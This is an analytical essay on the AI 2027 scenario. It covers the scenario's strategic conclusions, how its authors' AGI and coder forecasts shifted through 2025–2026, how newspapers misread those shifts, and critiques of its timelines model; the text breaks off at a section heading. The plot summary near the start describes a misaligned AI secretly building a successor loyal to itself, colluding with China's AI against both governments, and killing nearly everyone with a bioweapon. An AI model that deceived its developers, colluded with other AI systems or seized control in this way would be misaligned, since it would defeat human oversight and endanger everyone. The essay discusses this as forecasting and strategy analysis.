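# Testing whether AI strategy drawn from the AI 2027 scenario survives changes in its timeline forecasts

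## What AI 2027 said and which strategic conclusions rest on its dates

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario in which an American company automates its own AI research and, within a year, develops superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, published it on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024, led the work and wrote it with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, who handled the forecasts of computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable, which probably helped the scenario reach many more people. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people read it, including US Vice President Vance.

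Many of those readers drew conflicting conclusions about what to do. Some wanted to beat China to superintelligence, while others wanted everyone to slow down. The authors moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again during 2026, so anyone who built a strategy on the scenario has to ask how much of that strategy depended on the 2027 date.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) call *AI 2027* a forecast and "not a recommendation or exhortation". They aimed for predictive accuracy and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The year 2027 was the single year they thought most likely, not their median. In an appendix they state one preference, that slowing down is a better choice than racing, but they decline to endorse many of the actions in either of the scenario's two endings.

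In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland explained that the team tried to get the large things right (the dates, whether the AI is misaligned, how far the government gets involved) and then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. He recalled giving the specific goals that the AI develops in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The team meant the general shape of the year seriously, but a strategist should not rely on details such as the month in which the spies strike.

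### The plot and its two endings

The leading company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. By early 2026, its AI systems help it make algorithmic progress 50% faster than its staff could alone. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this an "AI R&D progress multiplier" of 1.5, meaning that one week of work with AI yields as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which account for half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which AI research assistants do not speed up.

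In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power and is about six months behind. Its leadership begins to combine the country's AI companies into one effort centered on DeepCent, a fictional company. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-2. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without paying to develop it. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do no serious damage.

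In AI 2027, AI automates coding in March 2027. Two algorithmic breakthroughs give OpenBrain a new system, Agent-3, and the company runs 200,000 copies of it, equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at thirty times human speed. This speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because research also depends on computing power for experiments and skill at choosing the right ones. AI 2027 calls this skill research taste, and the AI acquires it over the summer. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human, and 300,000 copies of it make about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

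Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that training has given it goals its developers did not intend. It starts designing a successor that will be loyal to Agent-4 rather than the company. OpenBrain's safety researchers notice warning signs, though nothing conclusive, and ask the company to stop using Agent-4. Others object that DeepCent is two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times. The story forks when a committee of company executives and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

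In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, superintelligence arrives by December 2027, and over the next two years the US and Chinese governments hand their economies and militaries to AI systems that have secretly made a deal with each other. In mid-2030, once there are enough robots to do without people, the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and rebuilds from models whose reasoning humans can read in plain English, while the president gives the company its American rivals' computing power. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, does what its overseers want, and makes a deal with China's misaligned AI. Humanity survives, and a small committee controls the superintelligence.

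The happier ending depends on luck. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried for some time to write a slowdown that would work even if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment, but could not find one whose geopolitics seemed realistic to them. Five people's failure to imagine such a slowdown proves little about the world, but it shows how hard a late pause is in the scenario.

### Milestones and the time horizon

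AI 2027 uses four milestones to track progress from automated coding to superintelligence. The dates below come from the scenario's race ending, and the multipliers come from the summary that the AI Futures Project published alongside the scenario.

| Milestone | Meaning | Date | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Does all the coding in AI research, far faster and more cheaply than the best engineers | March 2027 | 4 |
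| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The same for every cognitive task in AI research, so that human researchers are no longer needed | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 |

AI 2027 introduces Agent-4 as the superhuman researcher in its September chapter, a month after the date in the table. The two dates are consistent if OpenBrain crosses the threshold in August and Agent-4, with a multiplier of about 50, is already past it.

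The authors' later forecasts use two further terms. The Automated Coder (AC), which they have used since December 2025, is a lower bar than the superhuman coder. An AI meets it when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose the AI. Lifland told AXRP that a superhuman coder must match the company's whole coding staff with thirty copies of each person, all working thirty times faster. Forecasts for the two milestones are therefore not interchangeable. TED-AI, or top-expert-dominating AI, matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. It is what the authors mean in practice by artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it is somewhat less capable than superintelligence.

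AI 2027 dated its first milestone using a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The measure, a model's time horizon, is the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled human needs. METR takes a set of software tasks, records (or sometimes estimates) how long human experts take on each, runs the model on all of them and fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon may take only five minutes on a task that takes a skilled human two hours.

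The measure's human times come from people who succeeded, so a task that only one person in ten thousand could do in an hour would still count as a one-hour task. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for the podcast and worked at METR at the time, raised this point.

Kokotajlo and colleagues read METR's data as showing that the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If each doubling kept taking less time than the last (superexponential growth), then by March 2027 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled human years. They thought this would be enough for a superhuman coder, but said they were very unsure what horizon the job requires.

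### Five conclusions about strategy

The AI Futures Project closed its summary with eight takeaways, and Alexander published a longer list of his own in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), with the warning that it spoke only for him. Five conclusions in this material bear directly on what a government or an AI company should do:

1. The United States leads China in AI by only a few months.
2. Stolen model weights can erase that lead.
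3. Whoever reaches superintelligence first gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.
4. Racing makes developers cut corners on safety.
5. A slowdown or an international deal has to be in place before AI takes over AI research.

The text supports some of them better than others. The short lead and the cut corners both appear almost word for word in the project's takeaways. The October vote shows them together, as officials see the warning signs but hesitate when they consider the two-month gap. AI 2027 also describes the decisive advantage, saying that by default the leading country builds up so large a technological and military edge that its rivals must choose between war, a deal and effective surrender. Alexander compares the rivals' position with that of a country about to face the first nuclear weapons. He suggests that if America is on course to get there three months before China,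 China may consider something as drastic as strikes on American data centres.

The word "erase" in the conclusion about theft somewhat overstates what happens in the scenario. After DeepCent steals Agent-2, it goes from six months behind OpenBrain to two, but it stays behind, mainly because it has about half of OpenBrain's computing power. Alexander's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), fairly describes the result as near-parity. This conclusion is also the one whose premise includes a calendar year, because the project claimed that no American AI company was on track to be secure against state-backed thieves *by 2027*.

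The demand for a deal before research is automated has the least support in the 2025 material. None of the eight takeaways states it, and the slowdown in the scenario begins after Agent-4 has already taken over the research. The closest support is the appendix in favor of slowing down rather than racing, and Alexander's remark that events at this speed leave no time for a grassroots campaign or safety legislation, so everything depends on a few company insiders. The explicit recommendation came later. AI 2040: Plan A, the follow-up published in July 2026, calls for an international deal between all major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The word "before" is an inference from the pace of the story, though a natural one, because someone who expects superintelligence nine months after automated coding would expect little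 time to negotiate once coding is automated.

These conclusions help explain how readers arrived at opposite strategies. A short lead, model weights that can be stolen and a winner-take-all prize make a good case for racing, and OpenBrain's leadership argues this way. But if developers also cut corners and the winner might lose control of what it built, the same short lead becomes the reason to seek a deal.

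### Four quantities behind the word "timelines"

When people say that the authors' timelines have changed, they usually mean one number. The five conclusions depend on at least four.

The arrival date is when a leading AI company first reaches a named milestone internally. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Takeoff length is the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence, which is nine months in the race ending and thirteen in the slowdown ending. The gap between rivals is how far the second developer trails the first, and it shrinks from six months to two. The scenario gives no single figure for the time institutions need to act, but this constraint comes up repeatedly. Trailing companies ask for regulation in July 2027, which is too late. Security clearances for OpenBrain's staff take up to two months. Replacing both countries' chips under the 2028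 treaty takes several months, even with superintelligences directing the factories.

Any of these can change while the others stay the same. Suppose a verified treaty between Washington and Beijing takes two years to negotiate and put in place (an invented figure). If the governments start when coding is automated in March 2027, they finish fifteen months after superintelligence arrives. If coding is automated in March 2031 instead and the takeoff still lasts nine months, governments that wait for automated coding are again fifteen months late, while governments that started in April 2025 would be ready almost four years before coding is automated. If coding is automated in March 2027 but the takeoff lasts three years, governments that start then finish a year before superintelligence. The two-month gap to DeepCent is the same in all of these cases.

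The quantities can move separately, but they may not. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in the scenario that if a superhuman coder arrived later, they would also forecast a longer takeoff. Lifland explained on AXRP that much of the uncertainty in both forecasts comes from not knowing how much capability a given amount of computing power and research produces. If coding proves harder to automate than expected, the steps after it are probably harder too. A delay with another cause, such as a chip shortage, would not necessarily mean that the later steps are harder, so the reason for a revision can matter as much as its size.

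This suggests an order for testing a strategy. The first step is to establish which milestone each date refers to and whether it is a most likely year or a median. The second is to check the models behind the dates, both for the arrival of automated coding and for the takeoff after it, because a number from a faulty model is weak support for any plan. The third is to find out how much of the change in the forecasts came from corrected mistakes and how much from new evidence about AI. Only then is it worth retesting each of the five conclusions on earlier and later dates and choosing a policy suited to the remaining uncertainty. The last step is to revise the scenario itself, for readers who still have the old year in mind.

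## Reading a forecast date and the record of revisions

The AI Futures Project has published dates for half a dozen milestones, and its members do not agree with one another. Subtracting one published date from another can therefore give very different answers about how far the forecasts moved. A reader can compare two dates only if they match on five points:

- which milestone the date is for
- whose forecast it is
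- which statistic it is (a most likely year, a median, or a model's output with every input at its median)
- whether it comes straight from a model or is the forecaster's own view after adjusting the model's output
- what it assumes about the world, above all whether anyone slows AI down on purpose

### Milestones and forecasters

Changing the milestone can move a date by years even when nobody has changed their mind. In April 2025 Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, and he added a year to get his AGI date. By January 2026 his medians were early 2032 for the Automated Coder and January 2035 for AGI, nearly three years apart. Superintelligence is a further step. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), it has to beat the best humans by twice the margin by which those humans beat the median professional.

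The choice of forecaster also matters. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030, four years before Lifland's. Neither had moved his own median by that much since the scenario came out, so mixing up their medians introduces a larger error than the revisions being measured.

### Most likely year, median and median parameters

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, posted in January 2026, corrected press reports about the project's forecasts. It defines the modal year as the year in which a milestone is most likely to arrive, and the median as the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. These can be years apart, because a milestone can arrive only a little sooner than expected but could arrive decades later. The probabilities below are invented, but they have this lopsided shape.

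| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability by the end of that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 15% | 21% |
| 2028 | 12% | 33% |
| 2029 | 9% | 42% |
| 2030 | 7% | 49% |
| 2031 | 6% | 55% |
| 2032–2040 | 25% | 80% |
| After 2040, or never | 20% | 100% |

The most likely year here is 2027, but the median falls in early 2031. Someone who held these beliefs could honestly set a story in 2027 while thinking there was a 79% chance that the year would end without the milestone. At launch, Alexander similarly suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning that only about one possible future in five would move faster. Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 by then.

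The median can also change while the mode stays the same. If the forecaster moves three percentage points from 2028 and three from 2029 to the last row, 2027 is still the most likely year, but the median becomes 2032.

Models can also produce a date that is neither a mode nor a median, when their builders set every input to its median value and run the model once. To get a median date, they have to run the model thousands of times, drawing the inputs at random from the ranges they find plausible (a Monte Carlo simulation), and find the date by which half of the runs have reached the milestone. The two dates can differ a good deal. Suppose that a milestone needs two unrelated advances, and that each has a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2030. With both inputs at their medians, the model gives the end of 2030. The chance that both advances have happened by then is 25%, so the median for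 the milestone is later.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) includes a model simple enough to run by hand, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an uplift of 20 would correspond to the Automated Coder. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. Kokotajlo's own median in the same post was November 2027, six months earlier, because he relied mostly on a fuller version of the model.

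### Model output and the forecaster's own view

A forecaster who knows what a model leaves out will usually adjust its output, and the project calls the result an all-things-considered forecast. In December 2025 the new AI Futures Model, run with Lifland's estimates, gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes and because AI companies might run short of training data.

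For TED-AI, Lifland adjusted in the opposite direction. According to the AI Futures Project, his median in January 2026 was a year and a half earlier than the model's because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Together, his two adjustments make the gap between automated coding and TED-AI about three years shorter than in the model's raw medians. For a government that plans to negotiate during that gap, this difference matters more than the date of automated coding.

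Forecasters adjust the model's output by different amounts. In August 2026 Kokotajlo moved his date for the Automated Coder only one month from the model's output. Brendan Halstead, who joined the published forecasts that month, thought the model's forecast was too confident and cut its 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

### What the dates assume

Since August 2026 the authors have based their dates on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that it was unclear what the earlier dates assumed. The supporting documents implied that the authors had allowed for government intervention and similar slowdowns, but they had not thought much about it, and some of them had assumed no such slowdowns.

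Assuming that nobody slows AI down is sensible for testing policy, since a government deciding whether to do so needs to know what happens if it doesn't. But this assumption gives earlier dates than a forecast that allows for a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and puts the chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that at 20%. If the two are independent, the chance that the milestone arrives by then is 40%. If a slowdown happens and the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong, because it assumed no slowdown.

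### The record

The table below gives all-things-considered medians except where it states a probability. Ranges in brackets run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so the forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival before the first date and a 10% chance of arrival after the second, or never. AGI means TED-AI throughout. The AGI medians up to January 2026 come from the project's correction. The later figures come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), the August update, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in November.

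| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 | – |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | AGI | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| | **Change of milestone: Automated Coder** | | |
| December 2025 | AC | – | Mid-2032 (mid-2027 to 2085) |
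| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |
| | **Change of milestone: superhuman AI researcher** | | |
| August 2026 | SAR | 50% before 2029 | – |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |
| | **Change of milestone: back to AGI** | | |
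| November 2026 | AGI | 35–65% before 2028 (range for all the authors) | 35–65% before 2028 (range for all the authors) |

Even the AGI rows are not uniform, because the project assembled them afterwards from old posts and interviews in which people used their own words. For example, Kokotajlo's figure for April 2025 comes from a remark about "the intelligence explosion", the period when AI rapidly improves itself. His figure for November 2025 comes from a post on X that put the date at "around 2030". When someone named only a year, the project used the middle of that year.

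The August 2026 ranges are more informative than the medians. Halstead's median for the Automated Coder was January 2029, with a range from January 2027 to January 2050. All three forecasters put the 10th percentile in the first half of 2027, within five months of one another, but their 90th percentiles are spread over forty years. A strategist preparing for the early cases can therefore take roughly the same date from all three, whichever of them turns out to be right about the median.

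These revisions are also small compared with the forecasters' earlier ones. The AI Futures Project puts Kokotajlo's median for AGI at about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and 2038 at the start of 2024. The oldest figures are rough (the 2070 is a guess based on Kokotajlo having given a 30% chance of AGI by 2040), but both men clearly moved their dates by decades.

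### The press reports of January 2026

When the project released its new model at the end of December 2025, several newspapers reported that the authors had moved their predictions to later dates. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which carried the Guardian's story, said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom" and that the authors now expected autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gave the same dates but called the change a delay of about three years, although moving superintelligence from 2027 to 2034 is a delay of six or seven.

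The old date in these comparisons was the authors' most likely year. The new dates came from a model run with each of Lifland's parameters set to its median. The project's website displayed his results by default, with a note in the corner saying they were his, but the newspapers presented them as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's own medians that month were late 2029 for the Automated Coder and December 2030 for AGI. The stories therefore compared different statistics from different forecasters, and mistook a model's raw output for a personal forecast.

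They had also compared dates for different milestones, an error the project did not list. The scenario's 2027 date was for the superhuman coder, while the new model's date was for the Automated Coder, which is easier to reach. This makes the delay look shorter, so it partly offsets the other errors.

The AI Futures Project found the same mix of old mode and new model output in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. It also accused the Guardian, Inc and the Mirror of implying that the authors had been confident about 2027. That seems harsh on the Guardian, at least judging by the version of its article in the Irish Examiner, which described 2027 as a "most likely" guess and added that some of the authors had longer timelines. That version and the Independent's article also quoted Kokotajlo's statement that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published",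 which undermined the comparison both papers made.

The authors accepted part of the blame, calling the comparison "tricky" because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. Alexander's blog post had given Kokotajlo's 2028 median on launch day, but the scenario's foreword, which far more people were likely to see, did not say that the medians were "somewhat longer" than 2027 until 22 November 2025. After the articles appeared, the project published its past medians in one place and switched the website's default display to Kokotajlo's parameters.

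### How far the dates really moved

The AGI forecasts can be compared most directly, because Kokotajlo and Lifland both gave medians in April 2025 and January 2026. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of the year. Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035, or about three and a half years on the same assumption. The Independent's "about three years" falls between the two. The forecasts had slipped by enough to matter, but by only about half as much as the newspapers' dates for superintelligence suggested.

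The model forecasts changed more than Lifland's own. With median parameters, the old model put the superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, depending on the version, and the AI Futures Project reported that the new one put it in 2032. This is a delay of four or five years for the same milestone and statistic. Lifland's forecast for coding moved by only about two years, from 2030 to mid-2032, although this slightly understates the change because the mid-2032 date is for an easier milestone. His forecast changed less because he had never fully believed the old model. In April 2025, his median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while the model's was December 2028.

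The delay did not last. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their medians for both the Automated Coder and AGI earlier by about a year and a half, which puts Kokotajlo's AGI median near the middle of 2029 and Lifland's near the middle of 2033. By August, both forecasters' medians for the Automated Coder were about two years earlier than in January.

In November the authors switched to forecasting the superhuman AI researcher, so their new date of 2027 can't be compared with the August medians for coding. Kokotajlo had also forecast this milestone in August, giving it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. If he now thinks 2027 is the likely year, his median has moved at least a year earlier in under three months. The wording of the definition also changed slightly. Lifland and colleagues now describe the milestone as roughly the point where a company would choose automated researchers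 alone over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. This still amounts to the full automation of AI research, so the new wording probably accounts for little of the shift.

Readers outside the project soon began to treat the milestones as one again. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, describes the November forecast as predicting superintelligence in 2027. But the 35–65% range is for TED-AI, which is less capable than superintelligence, and an author who gives a 35% chance thinks that even TED-AI will probably not arrive by then. The summary is odd because Tadepalli's main objection depends on distinguishing between milestones. He argues that evidence of faster AI research helps predict when AI can take over that research, but is little evidence of whether such an AI can then learn to match experts in every other field, where data may be harder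 to collect.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is more careful about this. He notes that "timelines" can refer to anything from the first system with a particular ability to the point after which human decisions no longer matter. He then puts the chance of reaching the authors' milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Since he and the authors define that milestone the same way, this is a real disagreement, though a fairly small one.

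In November, the authors' probabilities of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. A probability above 50% implies a median before 2028, and one below 50% implies a later median. The authors' medians therefore fell on both sides of the end of 2027, close to where Kokotajlo's had been in January 2025, before the scenario came out.

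## Checking the timelines model: what produced a date of 2027

The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's judgment rather than from a model. Lifland told AXRP that it was Kokotajlo's median for AGI when the team started writing in early 2024. His intuition then was that AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that the right training would mostly fix this. The team built its timelines model late in the project, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so the model mainly served to explain the team's reasoning.

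The model still matters because it is the detailed public argument that 2027 was plausible. It gives people who don't share Kokotajlo's intuition a reason to take the year seriously if it is sound, but not if it only restates that intuition in numbers.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive. One extends METR's time horizon trend. The other starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks and adds the time needed for everything the benchmark leaves out. FutureSearch, a group of professional forecasters, supplied its own estimates for the second method.

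### Extending the time horizon trend

The starting point was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. METR's long-run doubling time for time horizons was seven months. The doubling time since 2024 was about three and a half months, though that figure came from only a few models. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months and gave an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2.5 and 9 months.

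They disagreed widely about how long the horizon has to be. Lifland thought an AI able to do six-month projects fairly consistently should be able to automate large coding projects. But he raised the requirement to 10 years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and the people who set the human times were competent but often didn't know the code they were working on. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic required only 1.5 months, partly because METR's human testers have a horizon of only about 90 minutes when scored like an AI model. AI might therefore outperform people at many coding tasks long before its horizon reaches years.

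They also had to decide whether the doubling time would stay the same. Lifland gave a 45% chance to a constant doubling time (exponential growth), 45% to superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to doublings that get slower. Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10%.

They then added about four months for making the AI thirty times faster and cheaper than a human, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models internally than the ones they release. Finally, they allowed for AI speeding up AI research along the way. Lifland estimated that algorithmic progress would accelerate from about 1.1 times its unassisted pace to 8.5 times (5.5 in Jurkovic's estimate) when the superhuman coder arrives. They applied this speedup to every kind of growth, so even the case they labelled exponential grows faster than that. The simulation gave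 both forecasters a median in 2027 (August for Lifland).

### How the shape of the curve sets the date

It is easier to see which inputs matter if we leave out the speedup from AI research. The model counts working hours, 2,000 to the year, so Lifland's 10 years is 20,000 hours. That is 80,000 times the 15-minute start, or 16.3 doublings. Jurkovic's 1.5 months is about 250 hours, or 10 doublings. With a constant doubling time, each doubling takes 4.5 months. If each one takes 10% less time than the one before, then n doublings take

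4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (250 hours) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 months |

The 45 in the formula is the first doubling time divided by the rate of shortening, 4.5/0.1. However many doublings there are, they can't take more than 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after March 2025, in December 2028, whatever the starting horizon.

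Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder is eighty times as demanding as Jurkovic's. Reaching it takes 28 months longer on the exponential curve but only 8 months longer on the superexponential curve, so the choice of threshold matters little if the superexponential curve is right. Switching from the superexponential curve to the exponential one adds 16 months at Jurkovic's threshold and 36 at Lifland's. On average, changing the curve shifts the forecast by about 26 months, and changing the threshold shifts it by about 18.

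The rate of shortening matters too. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the 10-year threshold is 51 months away, compared with 37 months at 10% and 28 months at 15%. The April 2025 model used exactly 10% in every superexponential run.

### RE-Bench and the gaps after it

Lifland gave more weight to the second method. It starts from RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of research engineering tasks such as making a piece of AI code run faster. Each task is scored automatically, and the median human score after eight hours is 0.66. In early 2025 the best AI scored about 0.6 when allowed several attempts and scored on the best one. Lifland and Jurkovic treated the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human would average in eight hours. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, assumed it would level off at around 2.0, and projected that AI would reach 1.5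 in 2026.

An AI that saturates RE-Bench is still not a superhuman coder. The forecasters listed what it would lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks (about a month of human work) | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
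| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised skills of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of the medians** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

The simulation adds up the gaps, shortens the total to allow for AI's help with research, and counts forward from the date of saturation. Lifland's median was December 2028, Jurkovic's was in 2027, and FutureSearch's was January 2032.

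FutureSearch's forecasters reached a later date because they expected the gaps other than task length to take much longer to close. The shape of the time horizon curve had almost nothing to do with it, since they roughly agreed with Lifland about when AI would saturate RE-Bench and allowed less time than he did for reaching longer tasks. Schwarz, in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast* (2025), explained that the largest disagreement was over feedback. AI systems learn from human ratings or from automatic checks that code works, and much real work has no such checks. If a task takes a human six months, and people need that long to produce examples or verify results, it is hard to see how a company could train an AI to do it much faster. This weakness may not show up on RE-Bench, because AI agents checked their scores on it 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts.

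Schwarz also expected the cost of running AI to fall about tenfold a year, while Lifland and Jurkovic had started from fiftyfold. He thought teams of AI agents might have trouble dividing up work. FutureSearch then allowed for events outside the model, including government intervention, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and stumbles by the AI companies, which moved its median to November 2033. Someone could accept the superexponential curve and still get a date in the 2030s because of these other factors.

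In May 2025 Lifland revised both methods, following suggestions from Peter Johnson, an outside critic. The table gives each forecaster's median, with the 80% range in brackets.

| Forecast for the superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, April 2025 | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Time horizon, May 2025 | February 2029 (April 2026 to 2052) | – | – |
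| RE-Bench and gaps, April 2025 | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | January 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| RE-Bench and gaps, May 2025 | March 2030 (February 2026 to 2095) | – | – |
| All-things-considered, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | November 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The largest change in May was a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, which added 13 months to the time horizon method and 8 to the RE-Bench method. Lifland also made superexponential growth more likely to begin at longer horizons, and he stopped fixing the rate of shortening at 10%. Letting that rate vary widened the range of possible dates but added only about a month to each median, because the faster and slower cases nearly cancel out.

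### titotal's critique and the replies

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the model's code and write-up. His *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) argued that the model's basic structure was questionable, whatever numbers went into it. He had written most of the critique before Lifland's revision appeared, but thought most of his objections still applied. Lifland replied in a comment within hours, and the project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Lifland and Kokotajlo published a full reply in December, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025).

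#### Why superexponential?

He mainly criticized the superexponential curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had offered four arguments for it, and one of them supported the opposite conclusion. They had argued that progress was accelerating because companies were releasing models sooner after training than they used to. But if companies held older models longer before release, the gaps between when models finished training were longer than the gaps between their release dates, so progress was slower than it looked. Lifland agreed and dropped the argument.

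Another argument was that horizons had grown faster since 2024. titotal replied that a recent speedup is weak evidence for any particular curve, since it could be temporary or a switch to a faster but steady trend. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the speedup wasn't strong evidence and said they relied more on the two remaining arguments, which are conceptual.

One argument that later doublings of task length should be easier is that longer tasks have more in common with each other. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, skills that carry over from one long task to the next. But titotal doubted this for today's AI, which learns from huge numbers of examples, because there are many tutorials for short jobs and very few for year-long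 ones.

The other argument is that a superintelligence would beat humans at tasks of every length, which gives it an infinite time horizon. If AI gets there after a finite amount of progress, growth in the time horizon has to become superexponential at some point. titotal found an infinite horizon absurd if taken literally. In April, Lifland and Jurkovic had themselves doubted that METR's definition allows one, because success rates might keep falling as tasks get longer. By December, Lifland thought an infinite horizon was likely under that definition. He imagined human coders sped up a hundredfold, who could make 100 attempts at a task in the time allowed. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and they can recognise a success, they will finish the task 87% of the time.

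This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that growth accelerates in the range that matters for a superhuman coder, or that each doubling should take 10% less time. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that growth could stay close to exponential until AI is nearly superintelligent, though they think this unlikely. Lifland also tested the formula against his intuitions by estimating how hard the doublings would be at different horizons, without looking at what his answers would imply. He found that the formula accelerated too early, but kept it because he found nothing better that was as simple. titotal was therefore right that the curve was largely arbitrary. Lifland and Kokotajlo called the choice "fairly arbitrary" in their June comment, yet by December they thought they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

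#### The 15-nanosecond test

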